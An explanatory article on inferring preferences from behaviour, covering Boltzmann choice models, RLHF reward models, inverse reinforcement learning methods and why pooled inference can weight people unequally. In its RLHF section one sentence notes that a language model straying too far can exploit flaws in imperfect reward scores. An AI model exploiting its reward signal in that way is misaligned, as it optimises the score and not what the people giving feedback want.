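# Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, and why the result can be undemocratic

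## Choices, preferences and an equal say

Preference inference is the practice of estimating what people want from what they do. The designer of an AI system collects choices, such as a driver's turns, a reader's clicks or a reviewer's verdict on two draft answers, and fits a reward function to them. This function is a numerical score for outcomes or actions that represents what a person wants. Economists and ethicists call such a score a utility. The system then acts to get a high score. With one person, the main difficulty is that people make mistakes, so their choices are only partial evidence of what they want. With many people, another difficulty is that they disagree, and the method of inference determines how much each of them counts. A person's weight is how far the final objective moves when that person's preferences change, even if, as is often the case, nobody set that influence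 on purpose.

### Why designers infer preferences

Some designers write the reward function themselves, but this is difficult for a task like driving. A good driver weighs speed against comfort, and both against the distance to the next car, without assigning numbers to the trade-offs. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs may be hard to write down, and offered an algorithm that learns from an expert's demonstration instead. Hand-written driving rewards are often flawed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from earlier research and found near-universal flaws.

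*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options. Somebody who demonstrates a movement to a robot has chosen it from all the movements they could have shown. Somebody who switches the robot off could have left it running, and the robot can learn from that choice. The paper treats even a hand-written reward as one more piece of evidence about what people want. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

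Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that social networking sites use a person's past behaviour to select stories, advertisements and potential contacts. But that behaviour, such as clicking on a story, may not show what the person values. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, describes a smart pantry whose owner takes crisps whenever they are there. Its software records this as a preference for crisps, though the owner might rather eat something healthier and be taking the crisps out of habit.

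The third large source is explicit comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model and developers train the model on their choices. The practice is still in use. Anthropic, an AI developer, states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the kinds of text in the training corpus.

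### States, actions, policy and reward

In a flat where an automatic controller runs the heating, the state is the situation the controller faces (the hour, the temperature outside and who is at home). An action is something the controller can do, such as setting the thermostat to 18, 20 or 22 degrees. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "on a cold evening with somebody at home, choose 20 degrees nine times out of ten". The reward is a score for an action in a given state. For Ana, a resident, 22 degrees on a cold evening might score 2, 20 degrees 1 and 18 degrees 0.

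Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for the policy that collects the most of it over time. In preference inference, the designer works in reverse, using the controller's record of Ana's dial settings to infer the scores behind them. Ana's policy is how often she turns the dial to each setting, and it need not match her reward, since she may set the dial half asleep.

The same terms apply to chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the model's response as the action, so the policy is the probability of each response to a given prompt. Many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent of one another, which makes the problem simpler than the heating example because each case has only one state, one action and one score.

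### The Boltzmann formula

To infer rewards from choices, a designer has to assume how the two are related. The simplest assumption is that people always choose what they like best, but it can fail after a single mistake. Under this assumption, each of Ana's choices proves that the setting she chose scores at least as high as every other. If she picks 22 over 20 on Monday and 20 over 22 on Tuesday, in the same weather, the designer has to conclude that she likes both equally, even if she prefers one and picked the other by mistake.

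Boltzmann-rational choice is the usual repair. People choose better options more often, though not always, and the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The rationality parameter β measures how closely choices track reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always chooses the best option. With β = 1, Ana's rewards of 2, 1 and 0 exponentiate to 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probability of each choice, so she sets 22 degrees 67% of the time, 20 degrees 24% of the time and 18 degrees 9% of the time. With β = 3 she would set 22 degrees about 95% of the time.

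With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × reward of A) leaves

P(A over B) = σ(β × (reward of A − reward of B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. For Ana, 22 degrees is one point better than 20 degrees, so with β = 1 she picks it with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The probability is 88% at β = 2 and 62% at β = 0.5.

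Two features of the formula become important when there is more than one person. First, only differences in reward affect choices, so adding ten points to Ana's reward for every option would change none of her choices. Second, the formula multiplies this difference by β, so a careful person with a mild preference (β = 2, a gap of 1) has the same choice probabilities as a less careful person with a stronger preference (β = 1, a gap of 2). Designers can't tell these two people apart from comparisons alone. They often avoid the problem by setting β to the same value for everybody. The version that Liu and colleagues give for RLHF has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

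Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for a person who settles for a choice that is good enough on average. Of all the ways of choosing that meet that standard, it is the one that requires the fewest assumptions (the maximum-entropy distribution). A laxer standard gives a lower β, and this single number covers the effects of fatigue, haste and carelessness alike. Other models of noisy choice are just as plausible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which people do maximise utility, but their utilities fluctuate at random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses the Boltzmann model, but notes that it represents an inability to optimise the true reward, not learning or exploration.

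### How RLHF uses the formula

Liu and colleagues describe training in three stages. Developers first train a model that can already predict text to imitate good answers written by people. Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single right answer. Judging between two answers is easier, so in the second stage people see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, in which the question was who is president of South Africa. One model said Jacob Zuma, and another said Cyril Ramaphosa but noted that this could change. The person preferred the second answer.

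Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each response, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model scored the Ramaphosa answer one point above the other, that person's choice would have a probability of 73%. In the third stage, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage, because the scores are imperfect and a language model that strays too far can exploit their weaknesses. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the usual model of preference data in RLHF.

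These stages take no account of who made which comparison. The method assumes that everyone's answers reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) object that when the answers come from people who differ, fitting them this way is already "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". In other words, the method is a voting rule, but nobody has examined it as one.

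### Three tests of a democratic result

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, provides standards for evaluating the inference of preferences from behaviour as a way of making such decisions. Three of these standards are enough to identify most of what can go wrong.

The first is anonymity. Conitzer and colleagues state it for elections, where the result should stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Inferred preferences involve no ballots, so the equivalent test is to swap the preferences themselves. Suppose Ana likes 22 degrees and her flatmate Ben likes 18. If they swapped preferences and nothing else about them changed, the controller should choose the same temperature as before. A designer may have reasons to break this rule, and others can at least dispute that decision. Conitzer and colleagues suggest, for example, that some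 evaluators might deserve more say because they have more experience.

The second test is majority agreement, which requires that an option win if it beats each rival in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose a third resident, Chloe, likes 20 degrees best, while Ana and Ben each prefer 20 to the other's favourite. Then 20 beats both 18 and 22 by two votes to one, and the controller should choose it. Such a winner does not always exist, and a method can fail the test only when one does. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In it, three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.

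The third test, unanimity, is that the group should not get one option when everyone prefers another. All three residents prefer 20 degrees to 30, so the controller should never choose 30. This test is too weak on its own, because a controller that obeyed Ana and ignored the others would pass, since Ana wants whatever everyone wants. Anonymity rules out that controller, but it is also too weak on its own, because a thermostat stuck at 18 degrees treats all the residents alike.

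### Equal treatment of data, unequal weight

A method can handle every piece of data in the same way and still fail the anonymity test. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer a hundred questions of the form "20 or 22 degrees?" Ana prefers 22 and Ben prefers 20, each by one point, and they care equally. Ana answers more carefully (β = 2) than Ben (β = 0.5). Ana will pick 22 about 88 times and Ben will pick it about 38 times, so 22 gets about 126 of the 200 answers, or 63%. A designer who fits one reward function to all the answers, with β = 1, finds that 22 is better by about half a point, and the controller sets 22.

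Each answer counts once, and swapping Ana's and Ben's sets of answers leaves the total unchanged, so the method passes the test for ballots. But if they swap preferences while Ana stays careful and Ben careless, 22 degrees gets only 37% of the answers. The controller then sets 20, so Ana gets her way in both cases. Nobody decided that she should. Her influence comes from how she behaves, and it would also grow if she answered more questions than Ben.

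People who err can also be given too much weight, if the designer overestimates how careless they are. If the designer had estimated Ben's β separately and set it too low, at 0.25, the same 62 answers out of a hundred would imply a gap of two points in favour of 20 degrees, twice what Ben feels.

Ben's slips are choice errors: he picks an option that his own preferences rank lower. People also go wrong by being mistaken about the world. A belief error is a matter of assigning low probability to what then happens. If Ben sets the dial to 18 because he is sure of a mild night, and it freezes, he has chosen correctly by his own lights and still wakes up cold. Evans and colleagues show how easily an observer can confuse the two. In one of their examples a simulated person takes a long way round to a vegetarian café, in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. Perhaps the detour is random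 error. Perhaps the person wanted noodles and did not know about the closure, in which case the route is good evidence of a taste that a model with nothing but noise in it would miss. (The authors consider a third explanation, that the person was keeping away from a tempting doughnut shop.)

The two kinds of error also affect a person's weight in different ways. Choice errors, like Ben's, make the data from which the designer infers a reward less clear. Belief errors can matter even when the designer knows everyone's preferences exactly. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob, who is 90% sure that it is green. Before they see the cake, both prefer a policy that gives all of it to whoever turns out to be right over one that splits it in half. Under that policy, Alice gets none of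 the cake if it is green, even if she never makes a choice error.

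## Inferring one person's preferences from what they do

To infer what one person wants, a designer chooses the features that the reward may depend on, records what the person does, assumes a model of how they choose, and solves for the reward that fits their behaviour. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace a version of this problem to control engineering in 1964, when Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse optimal control problem and solved it for systems with a one-dimensional input. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem for reinforcement learning in 2000.

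The designer could also leave out the reward and train a machine to copy the person's actions. Copying is simple, as Parr (2024) notes in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, but not robust, because the training data cover only some of the situations the machine will meet. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point about motorways, where traffic differs on every trip and repeating an expert driver's exact path would not work. A machine that has the driver's reward can plan a new path.

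### From ten walks to one number

Suppose a woman walks through a park to the station each morning. The short path is muddy, and the other is dry but a kilometre longer. Over ten mornings she takes the dry path eight times, and a designer wants to know how much she prefers it.

The obvious features are mud and distance. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the designer only has to find the weights. For driving, they suggest features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. A feature the designer leaves out cannot get a weight. If the walker takes the dry path because it passes a bakery, the method will attribute that choice to the mud.

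Behaviour is easy to record here, since the person chooses between two options each morning. With other records, somebody has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of a video of two pilots flying a plane, in which a nod or a nudge of the controls may be an action. They also warn that a model's predictions can be nearly right for the wrong reason. If a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly.

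For the model of choice, take Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1. The walker then takes the dry path with probability σ(advantage), where the advantage is the reward of the dry path minus the reward of the muddy one. Her record is most probable if σ(advantage) is 0.8, and solving for the advantage gives

advantage = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

This estimate depends on the assumed β (with β = 2 it would be 0.69) and is based on only ten walks. If she had taken the dry path seven times, it would have been 0.85, and if nine times, 2.20. A walker with no preference would have about a 5% chance of taking the dry path at least eight times in ten.

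The estimate of 1.39 also combines two features, since it measures how much more she dislikes the mud than the extra kilometre. Her dislike of the mud might be 1.39, with no dislike of the distance, or it might be 2.39, with a dislike of 1 for each extra kilometre. We cannot tell these cases apart by watching her on more mornings in the same park, but they lead to different choices in a park where the dry path is three kilometres longer. She would usually still take the dry path in the first case and the muddy one in the second.

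Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not resolve this ambiguity about the reward. But in 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that if people's choices are noisy in roughly the Boltzmann way, their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward, apart from an added constant. A second park would be enough for the walker. Suppose the dry path there is two kilometres longer and she takes it six times in ten, which gives it an advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The second extra kilometre then lowers her reward by 0.98, so the mud must lower it by 2.37.

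### Every reward that fits

Ng and Russell assumed something stricter than noisy choice, namely that the person always acts optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the whole set of rewards for which this could be true. A policy is optimal if no single departure from it, followed by a return to it, would pay. For every action a, therefore,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

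R lists the reward of each state. P_π holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the person acts as usual, and P_a holds the same probabilities when they take action a instead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore compares the total reward they can expect after the usual action with the total they can expect after action a.

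If R is zero in every state, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds whatever the person did. The set therefore always contains the all-zero reward, as well as any other reward that is the same in every state. These rewards describe someone with no preferences, who loses nothing by any action, so they are consistent with any behaviour.

The inequality also does not determine how strong a preference is. If the walker had taken the dry path every morning, an advantage of 0.1 would satisfy it, and so would an advantage of 1,000. Her actual record includes both paths, so it satisfies the inequality only if she likes them equally, which is the same problem as with Ana's thermostat. Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. In Parr's account, the designer maximises the difference in value between the person's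 actions and the alternatives, caps the reward to keep the answer finite, and may add a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. A computer can solve this efficiently as a linear programme.

Without the penalty, the cap determines the size of the inferred rewards. Doubling the cap doubles the rewards, even though the walker's behaviour hasn't changed. This is harmless with one person, because doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, but not when a designer adds one person's reward to another's.

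### Matching features instead

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng showed that a machine can perform about as well as a person without recovering that person's reward. They describe a policy by its feature expectations, μ(π), which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good under any weights, so a machine that matches the person's feature expectations does as well as the person, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm runs in a loop:

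1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the person outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is no larger than a small tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

If mud is the only feature, the walker's feature expectation is 0.2, because she takes the muddy path on a fifth of her mornings. Suppose the first policy always takes the muddy path, so its feature expectation is 1. The walker beats this policy by the most if mud has a weight of −1, the lowest the algorithm allows. The best policy for that weight always takes the dry path. After that, no weight puts the walker ahead of both policies, because the always-dry policy beats her if mud is bad and the always-muddy policy beats her if mud is good.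 The margin is zero, so the loop stops with two policies. A machine that tosses a weighted coin each morning, following the always-dry policy 80% of the time and the always-muddy policy otherwise, has the same feature expectation as the walker.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends. They also prove that the final mixture's reward under the true weights is within ε of the person's, provided that the absolute values of those weights add up to no more than 1. The bounds on the number of rounds and demonstrations grow slightly faster than the number of features.

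But this method only guarantees that the machine will do about as well as the person. If the walker's two muddy mornings were slips, the coin-tossing machine will repeat them at the same rate. Abbeel and Ng also let the designer inspect the policies in the collection and pick one by hand. That could remove the slips, but only if the designer already knows which path the walker prefers.

### The maximum-entropy method

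Many distributions over behaviour can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them in 2008. They take the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the fewest assumptions, over whole trajectories. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

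Here R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to complete trajectories instead of single actions.

The designer then looks for the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. For N trajectories, the logarithm of their joint probability is

L(w) = sum of R(τ) over the observed trajectories − N log Z

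With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of L, which gives the direction in which to move the weights, is

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

where the expected counts are those that N trajectories would produce on average under the current weights.

For the walker, the weight on mud starts at 0. A person with this weight would take the muddy path on five mornings out of ten. She took it on two, so the gradient is 2 − 5 = −3. Moving the weight by half the gradient takes it to −1.5, where the expected count is 1.82. This is slightly too low, so the gradient is now +0.18 and the next step brings the weight back to −1.41. The steps get smaller and the weight settles at −1.39, where the expected count is 2 and the gradient is zero. In larger problems, every step requires computing a new policy for the current weights and how often that policy visits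 each state.

The features match at the end, as they do in Abbeel and Ng's method, but the designer also has a reward. A machine that maximises this reward, which is −1.39 for mud, takes the dry path every morning and does not reproduce the two muddy walks. This is an improvement only if those walks were mistakes, which is an assumption built into the model.

Researchers can also infer preferences from much larger records of behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. They used it to predict a driver's decision at the next junction, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip.

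### Keeping several candidates

Maximum entropy produces only one reward. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each one a probability. The designer begins with a prior, the probability they assign to each reward before seeing any behaviour. For each reward, they multiply the prior by the probability that a person with that reward would have produced the record, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

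Suppose the advantage of the dry path can only be 1.39, 0 or −1.39, and that the three values are equally likely at first. A walker with these rewards would take the dry path 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. The probability of her ten walks, in the order they happened, is 0.0067 if the advantage is 1.39, 0.00098 if it is 0 and 0.0000016 if it is −1.39. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives an 87% chance that she prefers the dry path, a 13% chance that she does not care and a 0.02% chance that she prefers the mud.

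The all-zero reward is less of a problem here. A Boltzmann-rational person with no preferences chooses at random, so this explanation fits worse the more the record favours one option. The prior still matters when the record is short. A designer who starts out 80% sure that walkers do not care about mud, and divides the rest equally, ends up assigning 54% to indifference and 46% to a preference for the dry path.

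### When the person knows that the machine is learning

In the methods so far, the machine observes while the person goes about their business. In an assistance game, introduced in 2016 as cooperative IRL, the person takes part in the learning. The person and the machine both receive the person's reward as their payoff, but only the person knows what that reward is. The machine starts with a prior over possible rewards and updates it while both of them act.

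In this game, the person can do better by teaching the machine than by acting as they would alone. Suppose that the walker loses 2.39 points for crossing mud and 1 point for each extra kilometre, but the machine has inferred from the first park that she loses 1.39 points for mud and none for distance. The machine is about to plan her walks in the park where the dry path is three kilometres longer. It would send her along the dry path, and she would lose 0.61 points more on every walk than if she crossed the mud. She could prevent this by first going out of her way to a fork where both branches are dry, and taking the shorter one. If she loses 0.5 points by making this detour, she would never make it for its own sake, but what it teaches the machine would more than make up for the loss on her first walk in the new park.

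The machine can also contribute, for example by asking which branch she would take. Because they have the same payoff, asking a question that takes her little effort to answer can be better than acting on a guess.

This works only if the machine interprets her behaviour as teaching. If it treats the detour as an ordinary walk, it may infer that she enjoys the scenery by the fork. When several people teach the same machine, each can exaggerate their preferences through deliberate demonstrations.

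### When the walker does not know about the short path

The estimate of 1.39 assumed that the walker chose between two paths every morning. If she does not know the short path exists, she has only one option and takes it with probability 1, whatever she thinks of mud. Her walks along the dry path then contain no information about her preference.

Suppose that this was her situation for the first eight mornings. She noticed the short path on her way home that evening, and took it on both of the remaining mornings. The totals are still eight and two, so the maximum-entropy method, which uses only the totals, still puts the dry path ahead by 1.39. But on the only two occasions when she had a choice, she chose the mud. With the same three candidates and equal priors as before, the designer should conclude the opposite:

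| Candidate | If she knew both paths all along | If she found the short path after eight walks |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the dry path (1.39) | 87% | 4% |
| Does not care (0) | 13% | 27% |
| Prefers the muddy path (−1.39) | 0.02% | 69% |

No choice of β would have corrected this, because β changes only the size of the inferred preference, not its direction. The order of the walks could help, since eight dry mornings followed by two muddy ones suggests that the person discovered something. But the model can use the order only if its designer thought of that possibility and built it in.

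Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a designer wrongly believes a person could have taken an action, the designer may infer that the person strongly values not taking it. An observer who overestimates what a person knows makes a similar mistake, as in Evans and colleagues' example of the closed noodle shop.

Uncertainty can also make inference easier when the observer knows how uncertain the person is, as Laidlaw and Russell found in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. One of their examples is the decision whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test has come back negative, no official would quarantine the traveller, so the observer learns nothing from the decision. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement.

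The walker could reveal her trade-off in the same way. Suppose a forecast tells her each morning how likely the short path is to be muddy. If she dislikes mud 2.39 times as much as the extra kilometre, and she chooses without error, she should take the short path whenever the chance of mud is below 1 / 2.39, or 42%. An observer who sees her switch at 42% learns this ratio. If the path were always muddy, the observer would learn only that she dislikes mud more than the extra kilometre.

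Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to find such a threshold grows in proportion to the precision required, and that no number is enough if the decisions involve no uncertainty. Some of their results also apply to people who choose imperfectly, such as those who ignore some of the information available to them. But Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer and the person agree on the probabilities, so their results don't cover a walker who has never heard of the path.

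### Learning from people who fall short

Recent work returns to Ng and Russell's idea of keeping every reward that fits the observed behaviour. These rewards may still lead to different policies in a new setting. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, propose a criterion for this case that selects a kind of average over the candidates.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the set to learn from several people who share a goal but pursue it imperfectly. Other researchers, including Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), estimate each person's skill or noise level. Kim and colleagues object that methods based on likelihood tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, even when they shouldn't be doing it. Their method doesn't model noise. The designer specifies a limit, ε, on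 how much reward each person loses compared with acting optimally, and the method keeps every reward function under which nobody loses more than their limit. The reward values must be at least zero and add up to 1, which excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere but not one that is equal everywhere.

For the walker with eight dry mornings in ten, let ε be 0.1. If the dry path is better by some amount, she loses a fifth of that amount on average, so it can be better by at most 0.5. If the muddy path is better, she loses four-fifths of the difference, so it can be better by at most 0.125. The method keeps everything between these two limits. To pick one reward from the set, Kim and colleagues choose the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. Here that gives the dry path an advantage of 0.5. (The figure is not comparable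 with 1.39, because the rewards now have to add up to 1.)

If the designer assumes the walker is more competent and lowers ε to 0.05, the advantage falls to 0.25. If she hardly ever loses much and still takes the muddy path one morning in five, the mud cannot be very bad. As with β in the Boltzmann model, the inferred strength of the walker's preference depends on how competent the designer assumes she is.

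Adding another person either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the rewards that remain. First, if some blend of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal, and their limits are small, then optimal behaviour scores nearly as well as possible under every remaining reward. The second guarantee holds even if nobody is close to optimal, as long as each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit.

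The researchers tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, which move a traveller from one square to another. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward. With the new method, the loss was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method given the same data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew more portals than the last, the maximum-entropy method's loss fell to 0.330 and the new method's fell to 0.002.

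A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model trained with the new method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than the 50% a constant reward would get.

These demonstrators were simulated, and their errors came from missing knowledge rather than random slips, like those of the walker who has not found the short path. Random noise describes such errors poorly, so the tests suit the new method. The method also had help that the walker's designer does not have, because for every portal that most demonstrators ignored, one demonstrator knew about it.

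The guarantees hold only if the stated limits are true. If the walker's real advantage for the dry path is 0.8, she loses 0.16 on average, which exceeds an ε of 0.1, so the method discards her true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may not be available in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. For the walker, performing well would have to mean getting her what she wants, which is what the designer is trying to find out.

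## Telling mistakes apart from preferences

The walker took the muddy path on two mornings out of ten. Perhaps she made a mistake both times. Perhaps she was late on those two mornings and the short path was exactly what she wanted. Her record is the same either way. The Boltzmann model treats the muddy walks as mistakes, but at least three other explanations fit the ten walks just as well:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a machine should do for her |
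|---|---|---|
| The dry path, by 1.39 points | Usually takes the better path, sometimes slips (β = 1) | Always take the dry path |
| On each morning, the path she took | Never slips | Take whichever path she would have taken |
| Neither path more than the other | Takes the dry path eight times in ten out of habit, whatever she wants | Anything |
| The muddy path, by 1.39 points | Usually takes the worse path (β = −1) | Always take the muddy path |

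The last row follows from the same formula, though it may look absurd. With β = −1 and an advantage of −1.39 for the dry path, the product is still 1.39, so she takes the dry path 80% of the time.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour is not enough to decide between explanations like these. They model a person as two parts. The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, bias and carelessness. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, π = p(R), and an observer sees only the policy.

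Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is, like the walker's habit in the third row. This planner fits every reward, so behaviour by itself can't rule out any account of what the person wants.

This ambiguity is worse than the one between mud and distance, which a second park could resolve if the walker chose in roughly the Boltzmann way in both parks. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem holds even when the observer already knows the person's complete policy, so observing more of their behaviour wouldn't help.

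A machine that has to act without knowing what a person prefers can't rule out a large loss. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. With two paths, a machine that chooses by tossing a fair coin each morning loses exactly half as much, because it is wrong half the time whichever path she prefers, while a machine that always takes the same path may be wrong every time.

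### Why simplicity does not select the right explanation

An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only a short addition to output the policy too, because it can apply the planner to the reward. So no planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy.

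But a programmer who has the policy can build several useless pairs from it with a few more lines of code:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

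All three are close to the minimum length. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a pair we would accept as a fair account of a person is longer, because it has to contain facts about that person's biases. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A complete account of the buyers would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

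It is also hard to tell a reward from its negative by simplicity. We can reverse the sign of the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour, and make the planner treat every reward as the old planner would have treated its negative. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. The new pair needs only slightly more or less code than the old one. These changes turn the first row of the table into the last.

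### What the result leaves open

The theorem about arbitrary rewards is certain, but the claims about simplicity are less so. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true pair is complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They also note that complexity depends on the programming language, and that somebody could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0. They exclude such languages from their proofs by requiring that operations like reversing a sign take little code.

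Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can also differ greatly in probability. In the proof, pairs count as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than some constant. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. Such a prior could strongly favour a walker who likes the dry path over one who likes mud and chooses badly. But the proof does not establish which of these two descriptions is shorter, and if the pair with the all-zero reward is shorter than both, the prior would favour that pair instead.

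The result does not rule out inferring preferences from behaviour combined with assumptions. If the designer assumes that the walker follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 every morning, and that her preference does not change from day to day, only the first row of the table remains possible. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that such assumptions cannot come from the observations. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as acting reasonably. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

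### Only the product of β and reward

A designer who assumes the Boltzmann model with a positive β still has to choose a value for β. Because choices depend only on β times the difference in reward, halving the assumed β doubles the inferred preference. For the walker, the product is 1.39, so lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the dry path's inferred advantage from 1.39 to 2.77. Watching her for a thousand mornings would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate β from the difference in reward.

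The scale, like the cap in Ng and Russell's method, matters only when the machine weighs her reward against something else, such as another person's reward or the cost of laying gravel on the short path.

A wrong β does a different kind of damage when the designer chooses from a fixed list of candidate rewards, because the rewards can't stretch or shrink to compensate. Take the three candidates from the Bayesian method (1.39, 0 and −1.39), again with equal priors. If her true β is 1, the ten walks lead to these conclusions under different assumptions:

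| Assumed β | She prefers the dry path | She does not care |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 18% |
| 1 | 87% | 13% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With β = 5, somebody who prefers the dry path by 1.39 would take the muddy one about once in a thousand mornings. Two muddy walks in ten would therefore almost rule out this candidate, even though it is the true one. Setting β too low only makes the designer less sure.

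Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that this asymmetry is general. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the model assigns to it under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the designer assumes. They recommend erring on the low side. (This advice is safer with one person than with several, since too low a β exaggerates a person's preferences, as it did Ben's.)

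They also tested how much estimating β helps. Simulated people in grid mazes first gave 20 pieces of feedback on four known rewards, and the researchers fitted β to this feedback. The method then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people chose very noisily, the fitted β worked much better than the default of 1 and about as well as the true value. It also helped when they were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were over-optimistic.

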